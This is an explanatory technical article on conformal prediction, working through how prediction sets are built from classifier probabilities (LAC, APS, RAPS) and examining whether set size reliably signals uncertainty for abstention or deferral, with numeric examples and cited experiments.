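# Prediction-Set Size as a Measure of Classifier Uncertainty and a Signal for Deferral

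## How a classifier's probabilities become a prediction set

Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of labels, built to contain the correct label at a rate the user picks in advance. A classifier is any model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of labels, such as photographs into species or scans into diagnoses. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues laid out the mathematical framework in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). The method works with any classifier that assigns a number to each label, and the most common version requires no retraining.

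A classifier has to name the animal in each of two photographs. For the first, a sharp picture of a fox squirrel in daylight, the method returns one label: fox squirrel. For the second, shot at dusk with the animal half behind a branch, it returns four: fox squirrel, marmot, mink and weasel. Can a user judge from the number of labels how far to trust the classifier on each picture?

Many researchers interpret the size of a prediction set as a measure of the classifier's uncertainty. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) shows the sets for three fox squirrel photographs of increasing difficulty and describes set size as an indicator of the model's certainty. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) calls this interpretation a heuristic whose basis in information theory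 remains poorly understood, and tries to supply that basis. To judge the interpretation, one has to know how the labels in a set are chosen, starting with the classifier's probabilities.

### Softmax probabilities and their calibration

A neural network classifier first computes one raw number for each label. The softmax function exponentiates each number and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. This produces the softmax probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. For instance, raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest softmax probability is called the top probability, and engineers often use it as the classifier's confidence. The probability assigned to the correct label is called the true-class probability. It is unknown for a new input because the correct label is not yet known.

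That arithmetic doesn't ensure that the shares match how often the classifier is right. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

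Whether real classifiers tend to be overconfident or underconfident is less settled than it used to be. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes overconfidence as the usual error, and early work on deep networks found the same. But *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image networks with three older ones on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, and found the recent ones underconfident on familiar data. ConvNeXt, one of the recent networks, labelled 86.2% of the pictures correctly with a calibration error of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an error of 0.038.

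Temperature scaling is a simple way to reduce calibration error. It divides all the raw numbers by one constant, fitted on held-out data, before the softmax step. This cut ConvNeXt's error to 0.016, but scaling can also increase the error on heavily corrupted images. On such images, the EVA network's calibration error was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. A user therefore cannot assume the direction or size of an unfamiliar classifier's calibration error.

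If a classifier's probabilities were perfect, a user could add labels from the most probable down until their total reached 90%, and the set would contain the true label at least 90% of the time. With a real classifier's probabilities, this procedure does not guarantee that coverage. Conformal prediction starts from the same softmax probabilities but uses labelled cases that were not used to train the classifier to measure how reliable they are.

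### The split conformal procedure

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. It needs a calibration set of labelled cases that were not used in training. Calibration in this sense sets a cutoff and leaves the classifier's confidence unchanged. The user chooses an error level, α, which is the share of cases in which the prediction set may miss the true label, so α = 0.10 means a target coverage of 90%. The user also chooses a nonconformity score, s(x, y), which is higher when the candidate label y fits the input x less well according to the classifier. The simplest choice is one minus the label's softmax probability.

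1. For each of the n calibration cases, compute the score of its true label.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". This score is the threshold, q̂.
3. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label.
4. Return all the labels whose scores are at most q̂.

The n + 1 in step 2 is the correction that gives the "corrected quantile" its name. It counts the new case along with the n calibration cases, and it matters most when the calibration set is small. With eight calibration cases and α = 0.10, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight scores, so the only safe choice is to return every label.

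In exchange the user gets a guarantee, which Zhang and Bates state in its two-sided form:

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The upper bound requires that no scores are tied. The lower bound holds for any classifier, score, calibration set size and data distribution, provided that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one population and draws without replacement from a finite pool are both exchangeable. Calibration cases from one hospital and new patients from another generally are not exchangeable.

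The coverage guarantee holds for arbitrarily bad classifiers because it comes from the counting in step 2, but how useful the sets are depends on the score. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, each set would be a random sample of the labels, large enough to reach the required coverage but useless for anything else. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls the choice of score the single most important decision in applying the method.

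### A worked example with 19 calibration cases

Suppose 19 labelled photographs make up the calibration set, α is 0.10, and the score is one minus the softmax probability. The sorted scores of the true labels are:

0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.19, 0.21, 0.24, 0.26, 0.29, 0.33, 0.37, 0.42, 0.46, 0.53, 0.61, 0.70, 0.80, 0.91.

Since ⌈20 × 0.90⌉ = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, which is 0.80. The prediction set therefore includes every label with a score of at most 0.80, or equivalently a softmax probability of at least 0.20.

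The same example shows why the guarantee holds regardless of how accurate the classifier is. Adding the score of the new photograph's true label to the list makes 20 scores. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to occupy any of the 20 positions. It falls at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the lowest 18, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%.

That 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new photographs. For any one calibration set, the long-run coverage is a fixed number that may be above or below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates show that this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For 19 cases that is Beta(18, 2), so the chance of coverage below 80% is about one in twelve. With 1,000 cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and they recommend roughly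 that number for most purposes.

If exchangeability fails, a larger calibration set does not help. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures* (2023) set thresholds on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with a 90% coverage target, and applied them unchanged to altered versions of the benchmark. Coverage consistently missed the target across several families of network.

### Three scores: LAC, APS and RAPS

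The score in the worked example belongs to LAC, short for least ambiguous classifier. LAC keeps every label whose probability clears one common cutoff. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, proved that if the probabilities are the true ones, this rule gives the smallest average set size of any rule with the same overall error level. The reasoning resembles shopping on a budget. Each label added to a set costs one unit of size and buys coverage equal to its probability, so the cheapest way to 90% is to buy the most probable labels first, wherever in the population they occur. (If no label clears the cutoff, the set is empty.)

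Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, objected to the common cutoff because it treats an input with one near-certain label the same as an input whose probability is spread over many. They started from an oracle that knows the true probabilities, adds labels from the most probable down, and stops once the total reaches 1 − α. With three labels at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the oracle needs two labels for 90% coverage and one for 50%. Their method, adaptive prediction sets (APS), imitates the oracle with the classifier's own probabilities and calibrates the total at which it stops. A label's APS score is the sum of the softmax probabilities from the largest down to and including its own.

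RAPS, the regularised version, comes from *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020). It charges extra for labels far down the ranking. In the form that *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026) gives,

RAPS score = APS score + λ · max(0, rank − k_reg),

where the rank is the label's place in the order of probability, k_reg is the number of labels that go free of charge, and λ is the penalty for each place beyond it. The penalty matters when the list of labels is long, because a running total may have to pass through dozens of tiny probabilities before it reaches the threshold.

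Suppose the classifier receives a new photograph and produces the probabilities in the table. The RAPS column uses λ = 0.10 and k_reg = 2.

| Label | Softmax probability | LAC score | APS score | RAPS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox squirrel | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| marmot | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| mink | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| weasel | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.16 |
| beaver | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

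With the LAC threshold of 0.80, the prediction set contains fox squirrel and marmot. APS uses a separate threshold, calculated from the APS scores of the same 19 calibration photographs. In one photograph, the true label ranked second with a probability of 0.20, behind a wrong label with 0.67, so its APS score is 0.67 + 0.20 = 0.87. If the 18th smallest of the 19 APS scores is 0.90, that score is the threshold, and the APS prediction set contains fox squirrel, marmot and mink.

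Implementations differ on whether to include the next most probable label, which takes the running total past the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates include it to guard against empty sets. Under their rule, the set also contains weasel, making four labels. Including the extra label can raise coverage but can't lower it.

For RAPS, the user recalibrates with the penalty included. Suppose only one calibration photograph had its true label ranked below second place, and its score was already the largest. The threshold then stays at 0.90. Mink's penalised score of 0.97 now exceeds it, so the set shrinks to fox squirrel and marmot. The same photograph and probabilities have now given sets of two, three and four labels, all at the same error level.

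The simple APS score can be poor even when the classifier is confident and right. A calibration photograph whose true label ranks first with a probability of 0.90 scores 0.90, among the worst of the 19. Under LAC the same photograph scores 0.10, the best of all. Romano and colleagues avoid this problem by randomising the score. It counts the probabilities of all the higher-ranked labels in full, but only a random fraction of the label's own. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, the randomised scores have the same distribution for every input, easy or hard, so it is fair to apply one threshold to all of them. Angelopoulos and Bates remark that practitioners usually leave out the randomisation.

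### What 90% coverage can hide

The guarantee concerns marginal coverage, the rate at which sets contain the true label, averaged over all cases. Conditional coverage is the same rate for a particular input or kind of input, and the two can differ greatly. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. A method whose sets always contain the true label for A and never for B has 90% marginal coverage.

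A less extreme case shows how this can happen when the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. In this example, 80% of inputs are easy, with one label that is practically certain. The other 20% are hard, and their labels have true probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. A LAC cutoff of 0.40 keeps exactly one label for every input. Coverage is 100% on the easy inputs and 50% on the hard ones, so the average is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. No rule reaches 90% with smaller sets on average. But a user with a hard input gets a single label that is wrong half the time. The oracle behind APS would give each hard input three labels, whose probabilities add up to 0.90.

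Romano and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data with ten labels, where one feature took an unusual value in a fifth of the cases. They estimated coverage in the slice of the data where it was lowest. With the common cutoff, coverage there was well below 90%, even when they supplied the true probabilities. APS with the true probabilities kept coverage at 90%, but its sets were slightly larger. When the classifier estimated the probabilities, coverage with APS was close to 90% or slightly below.

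Groups can also be defined by the labels themselves. Sadinle and colleagues give an example in which one of two classes makes up 95% of the population. The common class gets almost full coverage, while coverage of the rare class can be quite low. To fix this, they propose a separate cutoff for each class. *Using Set Learning to Improve Set-Valued Classifiers on Long-tailed Data* (2026) describes the same problem at a larger scale, where the common classes in highly imbalanced data can dominate the average while coverage of rare ones falls significantly below the target. If the rare class is a dangerous disease, the prediction sets for patients who have it may often leave it out, even when average coverage meets the target.

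In general, no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage, meaning 90% coverage for every individual input. When inputs vary continuously, as measurements do, a method that guaranteed it for every possible data distribution would have to return all the labels. Useful methods can therefore only approximate conditional coverage, and *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats measuring how close they come as a task in its own right. A related design goal is adaptivity, which means that sets are larger for harder inputs and smaller for easier ones, and which the coverage guarantee does not imply.

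### Kinds of uncertainty and ways to act on it

A prediction set can contain four labels because of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, and the set alone does not show which. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data and would remain even with a perfect model. If the dusk photograph is so dark that a squirrel and a marmot would look alike in it, more training won't help the classifier tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data, as when the picture is clear but the classifier was trained on very few marmots.

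A user who decides that the classifier is too uncertain about a case usually abstains or defers. Abstention means giving no prediction. Sadinle and colleagues treat it as a special case of set-valued classification, since giving no prediction amounts to returning every label. Deferral means passing the case to a person or another system, for instance by sending the dusk photograph to a zoologist.

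## How the probability of the true class relates to set size

Using set size to decide when to abstain or defer requires knowing how softmax probabilities determine set size. For LAC, most of this follows from simple arithmetic. A high true-class probability forces the set to be small, but the set can also be small when that probability is not high.

### Size bounds under LAC

Let t be LAC's cutoff, the lowest softmax probability that gets a label into the set. In the worked example with 19 photographs, t was 0.20.

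The probabilities add up to one, and every label in the set has a probability of at least t, so the set can hold at most 1/t labels. With t = 0.20 the limit is five labels, whether the classifier chooses among ten or a thousand.

Now let p be the true-class probability. If p is at least t, the true label is in the set, and all the other labels share the remaining 1 − p. Each of them needs at least t to get in, so

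set size ≤ 1 + (1 − p)/t.

When t = 0.20, a true-class probability of 0.90 gives a bound of 1.5, so the set has one label. At 0.50 the bound is 3.5, so the set has at most three labels, and at 0.20 it can have up to five. Any true-class probability above 0.80 guarantees a single-label set.

If p is below t, the set excludes the true label. The wrong labels share the remaining probability, 1 − p, so the set may contain none of them and can contain at most (1 − p)/t. A set with exactly one label can therefore be wrong.

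A user sees the set size but not p, so it helps to solve the inequality for p. A set of k labels implies that the true-class probability is at most 1 − (k − 1)t. At t = 0.20, three labels mean at most 0.60 and five labels mean at most 0.20. For a single label the upper limit is 1, which is uninformative. Set size never gives a useful lower limit, because the true label may be outside the set and have a probability near zero. Calibration controls how often the true label is outside the set (about 10% of cases when α = 0.10), but it doesn't identify those cases.

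### Four photographs at two cutoffs

Suppose a classifier assigns the probabilities below to four photographs of fox squirrels. The last two columns give the LAC sets at cutoffs of 0.20 and 0.55.

| Photograph | fox squirrel (true) | marmot | mink | weasel | beaver | Set at t = 0.20 | Set at t = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | fox squirrel | fox squirrel |
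| two-way tie | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | fox squirrel, marmot | empty |
| diffuse | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.13 | fox squirrel, marmot, mink | empty |
| confidently wrong | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | marmot | marmot |

At 0.20, the true-class probability falls from 0.94 to 0.48 to 0.26 across the first three photographs, and the set grows from one label to two to three, as one would hope. But the fourth photograph has the lowest true-class probability, and its set has only one label, like the first photograph's. A user who receives "fox squirrel" for the first and "marmot" for the fourth cannot tell from the set sizes that only one of these answers is right.

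Lowering the cutoff can return the true label to the set. At t = 0.04, the fourth set contains marmot and the true label, fox squirrel. It is then the same size as the tied photograph's set, while the diffuse photograph's set has grown to all five labels. If the classifier had given fox squirrel a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.04, the set would still have excluded it at that cutoff.

Switching to another score doesn't remove the problem. A good photograph of an actual marmot could produce the same five numbers as the fourth row. Any score computed only from softmax probabilities would then be the same for both photographs, even though the classifier is right about one and wrong about the other.

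### Why empty sets arise

At a cutoff of 0.55, no set can have more than one label, since two labels cannot both have a probability above one half. The tied and diffuse photographs, on which the classifier is most uncertain, now get no labels. Someone who took larger sets to mean more uncertainty would rank these two as the most certain of the four, and a rule that deferred every set with two or more labels would defer none of them.

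The same reversal can happen at a threshold of 0.20 if the probability is spread across enough labels. When the classifier divides it equally among m labels, the set contains all m if m is five or less. With six labels, each gets 0.167 and the set is empty. So set size under LAC rises with the classifier's uncertainty up to a point and then drops to zero.

High cutoffs come from accurate classifiers and loose error levels. Calibration places t so that at least a share 1 − α of the calibration cases have a true-class probability of t or more. If t is above 0.5, the true label in each of those cases has more than half of the probability, so it must be the top label. A cutoff above 0.5 therefore requires the classifier's accuracy on the calibration cases to be at least 1 − α, the target coverage. Raising α can lift the cutoff above 0.5. In the example with 19 photographs, increasing α from 0.10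 to 0.30 moves the threshold from the 18th smallest score to the 14th, which is 0.46, and the cutoff rises from 0.20 to 0.54.

When a classifier's accuracy is higher than the coverage of its LAC sets, some of those sets must be empty. Every nonempty LAC set includes the top label, so LAC can leave out a correct top label only by returning an empty set. For example, if a classifier has 95% accuracy and calibration at α = 0.10 brings coverage down to about 90%, at least about 5% of the sets must be empty.

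Measurements in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) agree with this. Dabah and Tirer ran LAC at α = 0.10 with two networks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had accuracies of 94.6% and 95.3%, and the sets averaged 0.91 labels for both, so at least 9% of the sets were empty. Coverage was 90%, so true labels contributed 0.90 to that average and wrong labels only about 0.01. Nearly all of the misses were therefore empty sets rather than confident errors.

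Sadinle and colleagues call the inputs that receive an empty set the null region. They trace it to large error levels, to well-separated classes, and in practice to anomalies that fit none of the classes. They illustrate the effect of the error level with three overlapping bell-shaped classes in a plane. When the error level is 20% for each class, part of the plane has no label. At 10%, this null region shrinks and regions with more than one label appear. At 5%, the null region disappears and the ambiguous regions grow. They take a null region as a hint that the user can set a lower error level than the one first chosen.

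If the user wants to keep the error level, Sadinle and colleagues offer two repairs. The quick one fills each empty set with the answer of an ordinary single-label classifier. It costs little, since the average size ends up above the best achievable without empty sets by at most the share of inputs in the null region. But it can hide ambiguity. In the table it would give the tied photograph the single label fox squirrel on the strength of 0.48 against 0.46. The other repair lowers the cutoffs gradually, adding as few labels as possible, until no input is left without one. They recommend it when the user's main concern is to detect ambiguous inputs. (Other researchers leave the sets empty and treat them as grounds for rejecting the input.)

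### Two classes: size as a confidence cutoff

Many screening problems have only two labels, such as benign and malignant. The two softmax probabilities are then m and 1 − m, where m is the top probability (at least 0.5), so LAC set size depends only on m.

If the cutoff t is at most 0.5, the set always includes the top label. It also includes the other label, which has probability 1 − m, when the top probability m is at most 1 − t. If t is above 0.5, the set never includes the second label, and it includes the top label only when m is at least t. In both cases the set has exactly one label when m passes a fixed threshold, which is 1 − t for low cutoffs and t for high ones.

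With t = 0.30, for example, a scan with probabilities of 0.75 benign and 0.25 malignant gets one label, and a scan with 0.65 and 0.35 gets both. Deferring every scan with two labels is therefore the same as deferring every scan with a confidence of 0.70 or less. Conformal calibration is still useful because it picks the 0.70 cutoff from labelled cases and ties it to a coverage guarantee, but it does not change which scans a doctor sees first.

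As α rises from a very strict level, t rises with it, and the bar for confidence falls from near 1 towards 0.5. Once t passes 0.5, the bar rises again, and a more permissive error level gives fewer cases exactly one label, because more sets are empty.

With three or more labels, the equivalence can fail because inputs with the same top probability can have sets of different sizes. Two inputs may both have a top probability of 0.60, but one has 0.38 on a single other label, while the other has its remaining 0.40 spread over labels that are each below 0.20. At t = 0.20, the first input's set has two labels and the second's has one. If t is above 0.5, every set has one label or none, and the top probability determines which. LAC set size can therefore add information beyond the top probability only when there are at least three labels and t is at most 0.5.

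### Long tails under APS

APS compares a running total of probabilities with the threshold, so a label with a tiny probability can enter the set if the total is still below the threshold. The limit of 1/t labels and the bound based on the true-class probability therefore no longer apply.

Suppose a classifier with a thousand labels assigns the correct one a probability of 0.85 and spreads the other 0.15 evenly over the remaining 999, so that each gets about 0.00015. To reach an APS threshold of 0.90, the set must include more than 330 of those other labels. LAC with t = 0.20 would return one label for the same input. Real tails are less even than this, but they are long. If the top probability had been 0.91, APS would also have returned one label, provided it includes the label that crosses the threshold.

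*Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, the paper that introduced RAPS, describes how noise makes these tails worse. Far down the ranking, the order of the labels is mostly random. If the true label of 5% of the calibration cases is in that noisy region, a 95% threshold has to extend deep into it, which makes every set larger. The paper compared nine ImageNet networks at 90% coverage. ResNeXt101, the most accurate at 79.3%, had APS sets averaging 19.7 labels. ResNet18, with an accuracy of 69.8%, averaged 16.2, while Inception, at 69.5%, averaged 89.1. Average APS size was therefore a poor guide to how accurate these networks were. With the penalty that RAPS puts on low-ranked labels, the averages became 2.00 for ResNeXt101, 4.43 for ResNet18 and 5.32 for Inception, so the more accurate networks had smaller sets.

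Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *C-Adapter*, showed even more directly that APS set size depends on the shape of the probabilities. They attached a small layer to a trained network. The layer could change the probabilities but not the order of the labels for any image, and they trained it to separate the scores of correctly matched images and labels from those of random pairs. On ImageNet with DenseNet121, the average APS set size fell from 9.21 labels to 2.86 at the same target coverage.

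Randomised APS can also produce empty sets, but it does so when one label has a high probability, whereas LAC does so when no label does. The top label's APS score is a random fraction of its probability, and the set is empty if this score exceeds the threshold. This can happen only when the probability itself is above the threshold. Romano and colleagues give an example with a top probability of 0.6 and a target coverage of 50%, where the oracle returns an empty set one time in six. With a perfect classifier and a target of 90%, the oracle would return the correct label 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%. A user who wants to treat empty sets as a warning has to know whether LAC or APS produced them.

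### Temperature scaling and set size

If misjudged probabilities distort set size, an obvious step is to calibrate them first with temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant called the temperature. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them, without changing the order of the labels. Many conformal prediction experiments have applied temperature scaling as routine preparation, and Dabah and Tirer were among the first to check how it affects the sets.

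The experiments used six combinations of network and dataset. All six networks were overconfident, so the fitted temperatures were above 1. The table gives average set sizes at 90% coverage for two of the combinations. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

| Network and dataset | Temperature | LAC before → after | APS before → after | RAPS before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
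| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 1.524 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 1.227 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 |

Better calibration left LAC set sizes almost unchanged but made the APS and RAPS sets much larger. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, about a third of the images got larger sets, about half kept the same size, and a small minority got smaller ones, so a few extreme images did not cause the increase. The experiments in the RAPS paper applied temperature scaling before computing any sets, and that step may account for a good part of the APS set sizes it reported.

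Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, found the same with six calibration methods, two of which act during training. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet50, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 8.79% to 3.62% and raised the average APS set size from 4.91 labels to 6.69. With mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images, the error fell to 2.96% and the average set size rose to 12.5. They saw no clear effect on LAC.

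Dabah and Tirer proved that a temperature above 1, which flattens the probabilities, lowers the running total of the top few for every input, unless the probabilities were already all equal. This lowers the calibration scores and therefore the APS threshold. The set for a new input grows if its own running total falls by more than the threshold does, as it typically does.

For example, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the calibration case that fixes the threshold has probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, with the true label in third place. Its score is the sum of the first three, 0.90. Scaling lowers that sum, and therefore the threshold, to 0.84. Now take a new input with probabilities 0.88, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. Before scaling, its set contains only the top label, because the first two labels total 0.94, which is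 above the threshold of 0.90. Scaling lowers the top probability to 0.62 and the total for the first two labels to 0.78, which is below the new threshold, so the set grows to two labels. The case that fixes the threshold tends to be a hard one with flat probabilities, so scaling lowers its score less than it lowers the totals for typical inputs, which have one dominant label. Dabah and Tirer support this account with a local analysis under simplifying assumptions, so it explains the usual direction of the effect but does not prove it for every input.

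Scaling barely changes LAC's set sizes because LAC's cutoff moves along with the probabilities. With two classes, the sizes don't change at all, because scaling preserves the order of all the scores, both within and across inputs, and LAC depends only on that order. With more classes, scaling can reorder labels belonging to different inputs, which accounts for the small changes in the table.

Most networks in these studies were overconfident. An underconfident network, such as the recent ones that Hekler and colleagues measured, would have a fitted temperature below 1. By the same reasoning, calibration would then shrink its APS sets.

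Low temperatures shrink prediction sets. In ImageNet experiments by Xi and colleagues, lowering the temperature from 1.3 to 0.5 cut the average set size for the VGG16 network from 20 labels to 5. The trend reversed between 0.12 and 0.20, where the computer rounds the smallest probabilities to zero, making the labels in the tail indistinguishable. Instead of searching for a temperature by hand, Xi and colleagues propose choosing the one that brings the threshold as close as possible to the scores of the true labels, which makes the sets smaller.

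Smaller sets, however, can make coverage less even across classes. Dabah and Tirer looked at the 5% of classes whose coverage was furthest from the 90% target. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 with APS, these classes were off by an average of 12.6 percentage points before temperature scaling and 9.0 after, when the sets were larger. Dabah and Tirer suggest using two temperatures, one to calibrate the confidence shown to the user and another to balance set size against even coverage. This is sensible, but it makes set size hard to interpret as a measure of uncertainty, because the same network can return an average of five labels or nine, with the same accuracy and overall coverage, depending on a constant that the user picks.

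### Whether softmax is too weak a signal

Temperature scaling applies one constant to all inputs and cannot restore information that the softmax step has discarded. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* that set sizes cannot follow difficulty without this lost information. Their main example is two CIFAR-100 images classified by a ResNet-56. The network classified the first correctly with confidence 1.0, but it misclassified the second with confidence 0.998 and ranked the true label 27th. The second image is an example of the confidently wrong case from a real network, and LAC would return a single label for both images at any ordinary cutoff.

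The raw numbers behind the two predictions were much further apart. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw numbers, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raw numbers of 12, 5 and 5 give the same probabilities as 8, 1 and 1. To recover the overall level, Akhavan Attar and colleagues use the negative free energy, a quantity borrowed from physics:

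−F(x) = τ · log Σ exp(f_k(x)/τ),

where f_k(x) is the raw number for label k and τ is a temperature used only in this formula. The result is close to the largest raw number when τ is small or one label dominates. With τ = 1 it is about 12 for the first triple and about 8 for the second. For the two images it was 32.49 and 14.08.

To fix this, they multiply each label's APS or RAPS score by a smoothed, always-positive version of this quantity and then calibrate as usual, so the coverage guarantee still holds. Multiplying an input's scores by a number has the same effect as dividing its threshold by that number, so each input gets its own threshold, strict where the raw quantity is large and lenient where it is small. With the values above, the second image's threshold would be about 2.3 times the first's. For LAC, whose score they write as the negative of the probability, they divide instead.

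On familiar images, the gains depend on the error level. For ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the adjustment raised average APS size from 1.60 to 1.66 labels at 90% coverage but lowered it from 39.08 to 32.93 at 99%. The adjustment had a far larger effect on inputs that the network should not have been classifying. When a CIFAR-100 network calibrated at α = 0.10 was shown photographs of places from another dataset, average APS size rose from 6.18 labels to 86.76 out of a possible 100, while average RAPS size rose only from 3.70 to 5.53. This is probably because an APS score cannot exceed 1, so every label is included once an input's threshold passes 1. The RAPS penalty keeps growing with rank, which stops the set after a few labels.

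Akhavan Attar and colleagues' own results make it less clear that softmax is to blame for poor adaptivity. They grouped ImageNet images by the rank of the true label and compared average set sizes at 99% coverage. Ordinary APS sets were almost the same size throughout, with 39.08 labels when the true label ranked first and 37.82 when it ranked below 100th. With the adjustment, the average rose from 32.31 to 38.45 between those groups. But ordinary LAC sets, which are also computed from softmax probabilities, grew from 10.77 labels for the easiest images to 56.19 for those whose true label ranked between 51st and 100th. The adjustment reduced the overall LAC average only slightly, from 14.79 to 13.89. So softmax probabilities did carry a strong signal of difficulty on these images, but the APS sets did not reflect it. The tuning may have contributed, because the researchers chose the softmax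 temperature for each method to optimise its performance. If that favoured small sets, it would have favoured low temperatures, which push confidence towards 1 on easy and hard images alike.

The case for free energy as a measure of unfamiliarity also rests more on observation than on theory. Akhavan Attar and colleagues show that free energy tracks the input density implied by the model, but that density is itself defined from the free energy. Standard training computes its loss from the softmax probabilities, so it does not directly fix the overall level of the logits. Trained networks tend to produce higher logits overall for familiar images, but this tendency may be weaker in some networks than in others.

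Larger sets don't necessarily include the true label either. For the ImageNet images whose true label ranked below 100th, the sets never included it, with or without the adjustment.

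## The view that set size measures uncertainty

The view that set size measures uncertainty requires only that larger sets go with more uncertain inputs, either case by case or on average. It can hold even if a confidently wrong classifier sometimes returns a small set that omits the correct label. Supporters give practical arguments for the view and, more recently, mathematical ones.

### Sets that communicate uncertainty case by case

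*Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* lists adaptivity as a goal alongside coverage and small size, so that the sets reflect how uncertain the classifier is about each image. Its motivating example is a doctor whose patient most likely has a stomach ache. The doctor also needs to know whether the evidence rules out stomach cancer, and a list of the remaining diagnoses is more useful for this than the top diagnosis and its probability. On this view, set size is the number of labels that the classifier could not rule out at the chosen error level.

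A method that always returned five labels could reach 90% coverage, but its set sizes would give no information about uncertainty. Penalizing large sets can have a similar effect. In an experiment with a ResNet-152 and 20,000 ImageNet pictures, 552 sets had more than 100 labels without a RAPS penalty. With a heavy penalty beyond the fifth label, no set had more than five, so set size no longer separated the hardest pictures from the moderately hard ones.

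If set sizes do vary with difficulty, they have uses beyond informing a doctor. The same paper suggests spending a limited labelling budget on images with large sets, or running a low-compute classifier first and a high-compute one only when the first returns a large set.

### Average set size as a benchmark for language models

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, applied the idea to language models. Popular leaderboards ranked models by accuracy, but Ye and colleagues argued that equally accurate models can differ in how sure they are, just as two students can choose the same answer with different degrees of understanding. They converted five tasks, with 10,000 questions each, to multiple-choice form with six options. They took softmax probabilities over the option letters, calibrated on half of the questions at α = 0.10, and measured a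 model's uncertainty by its average set size on the other half. They reported set sizes averaged over LAC and APS and over three prompt styles.

The models, such as Llama-2 and early versions of Qwen, are long out of date, but the results still show how the measure behaves. Ye and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by set size for one model, InternLM-7B. With LAC, accuracy was 80.4% when the set had one label, 40.6% when it had three and 13.4% when it had all six. With APS, accuracy fell from 92.7% at one label to 34.9% at five. This is good evidence that size tracks difficulty for one model and one score. But accuracy at a given size depends on the score, since at three labels it was 40.6% with LAC and 63.7% with APS.

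Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. The ranking by set size differed from the ranking by accuracy on every task, which Ye and colleagues took as a reason to report both. When choosing a reply in a dialogue, InternLM-7B was right 43.7% of the time and MPT-7B only 24.4%, yet their average set sizes were almost the same (3.63 and 3.59). Two of the six options were "I don't know" and "None of the above", which the researchers had added to questions that already had a correct answer. A model that ruled out those two and guessed among the other four would be right 25% of the time and would need 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 labels on average for 90% coverage, which is close to MPT-7B's results. InternLM-7B's sets were no smaller, probably because average size at 90% coverage depends heavily on the hardest questions. The threshold has to be loose enough to include the true label on most of them.

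Some of the other reversals may be partly due to unequal coverage. On commonsense inference, Qwen-14B was more accurate than Yi-6B (91.0% against 76.5%) but had slightly larger sets (2.02 labels against 1.88). Its sets also contained the right answer more often (95.3% of cases against 92.4%), and higher coverage usually requires larger sets.

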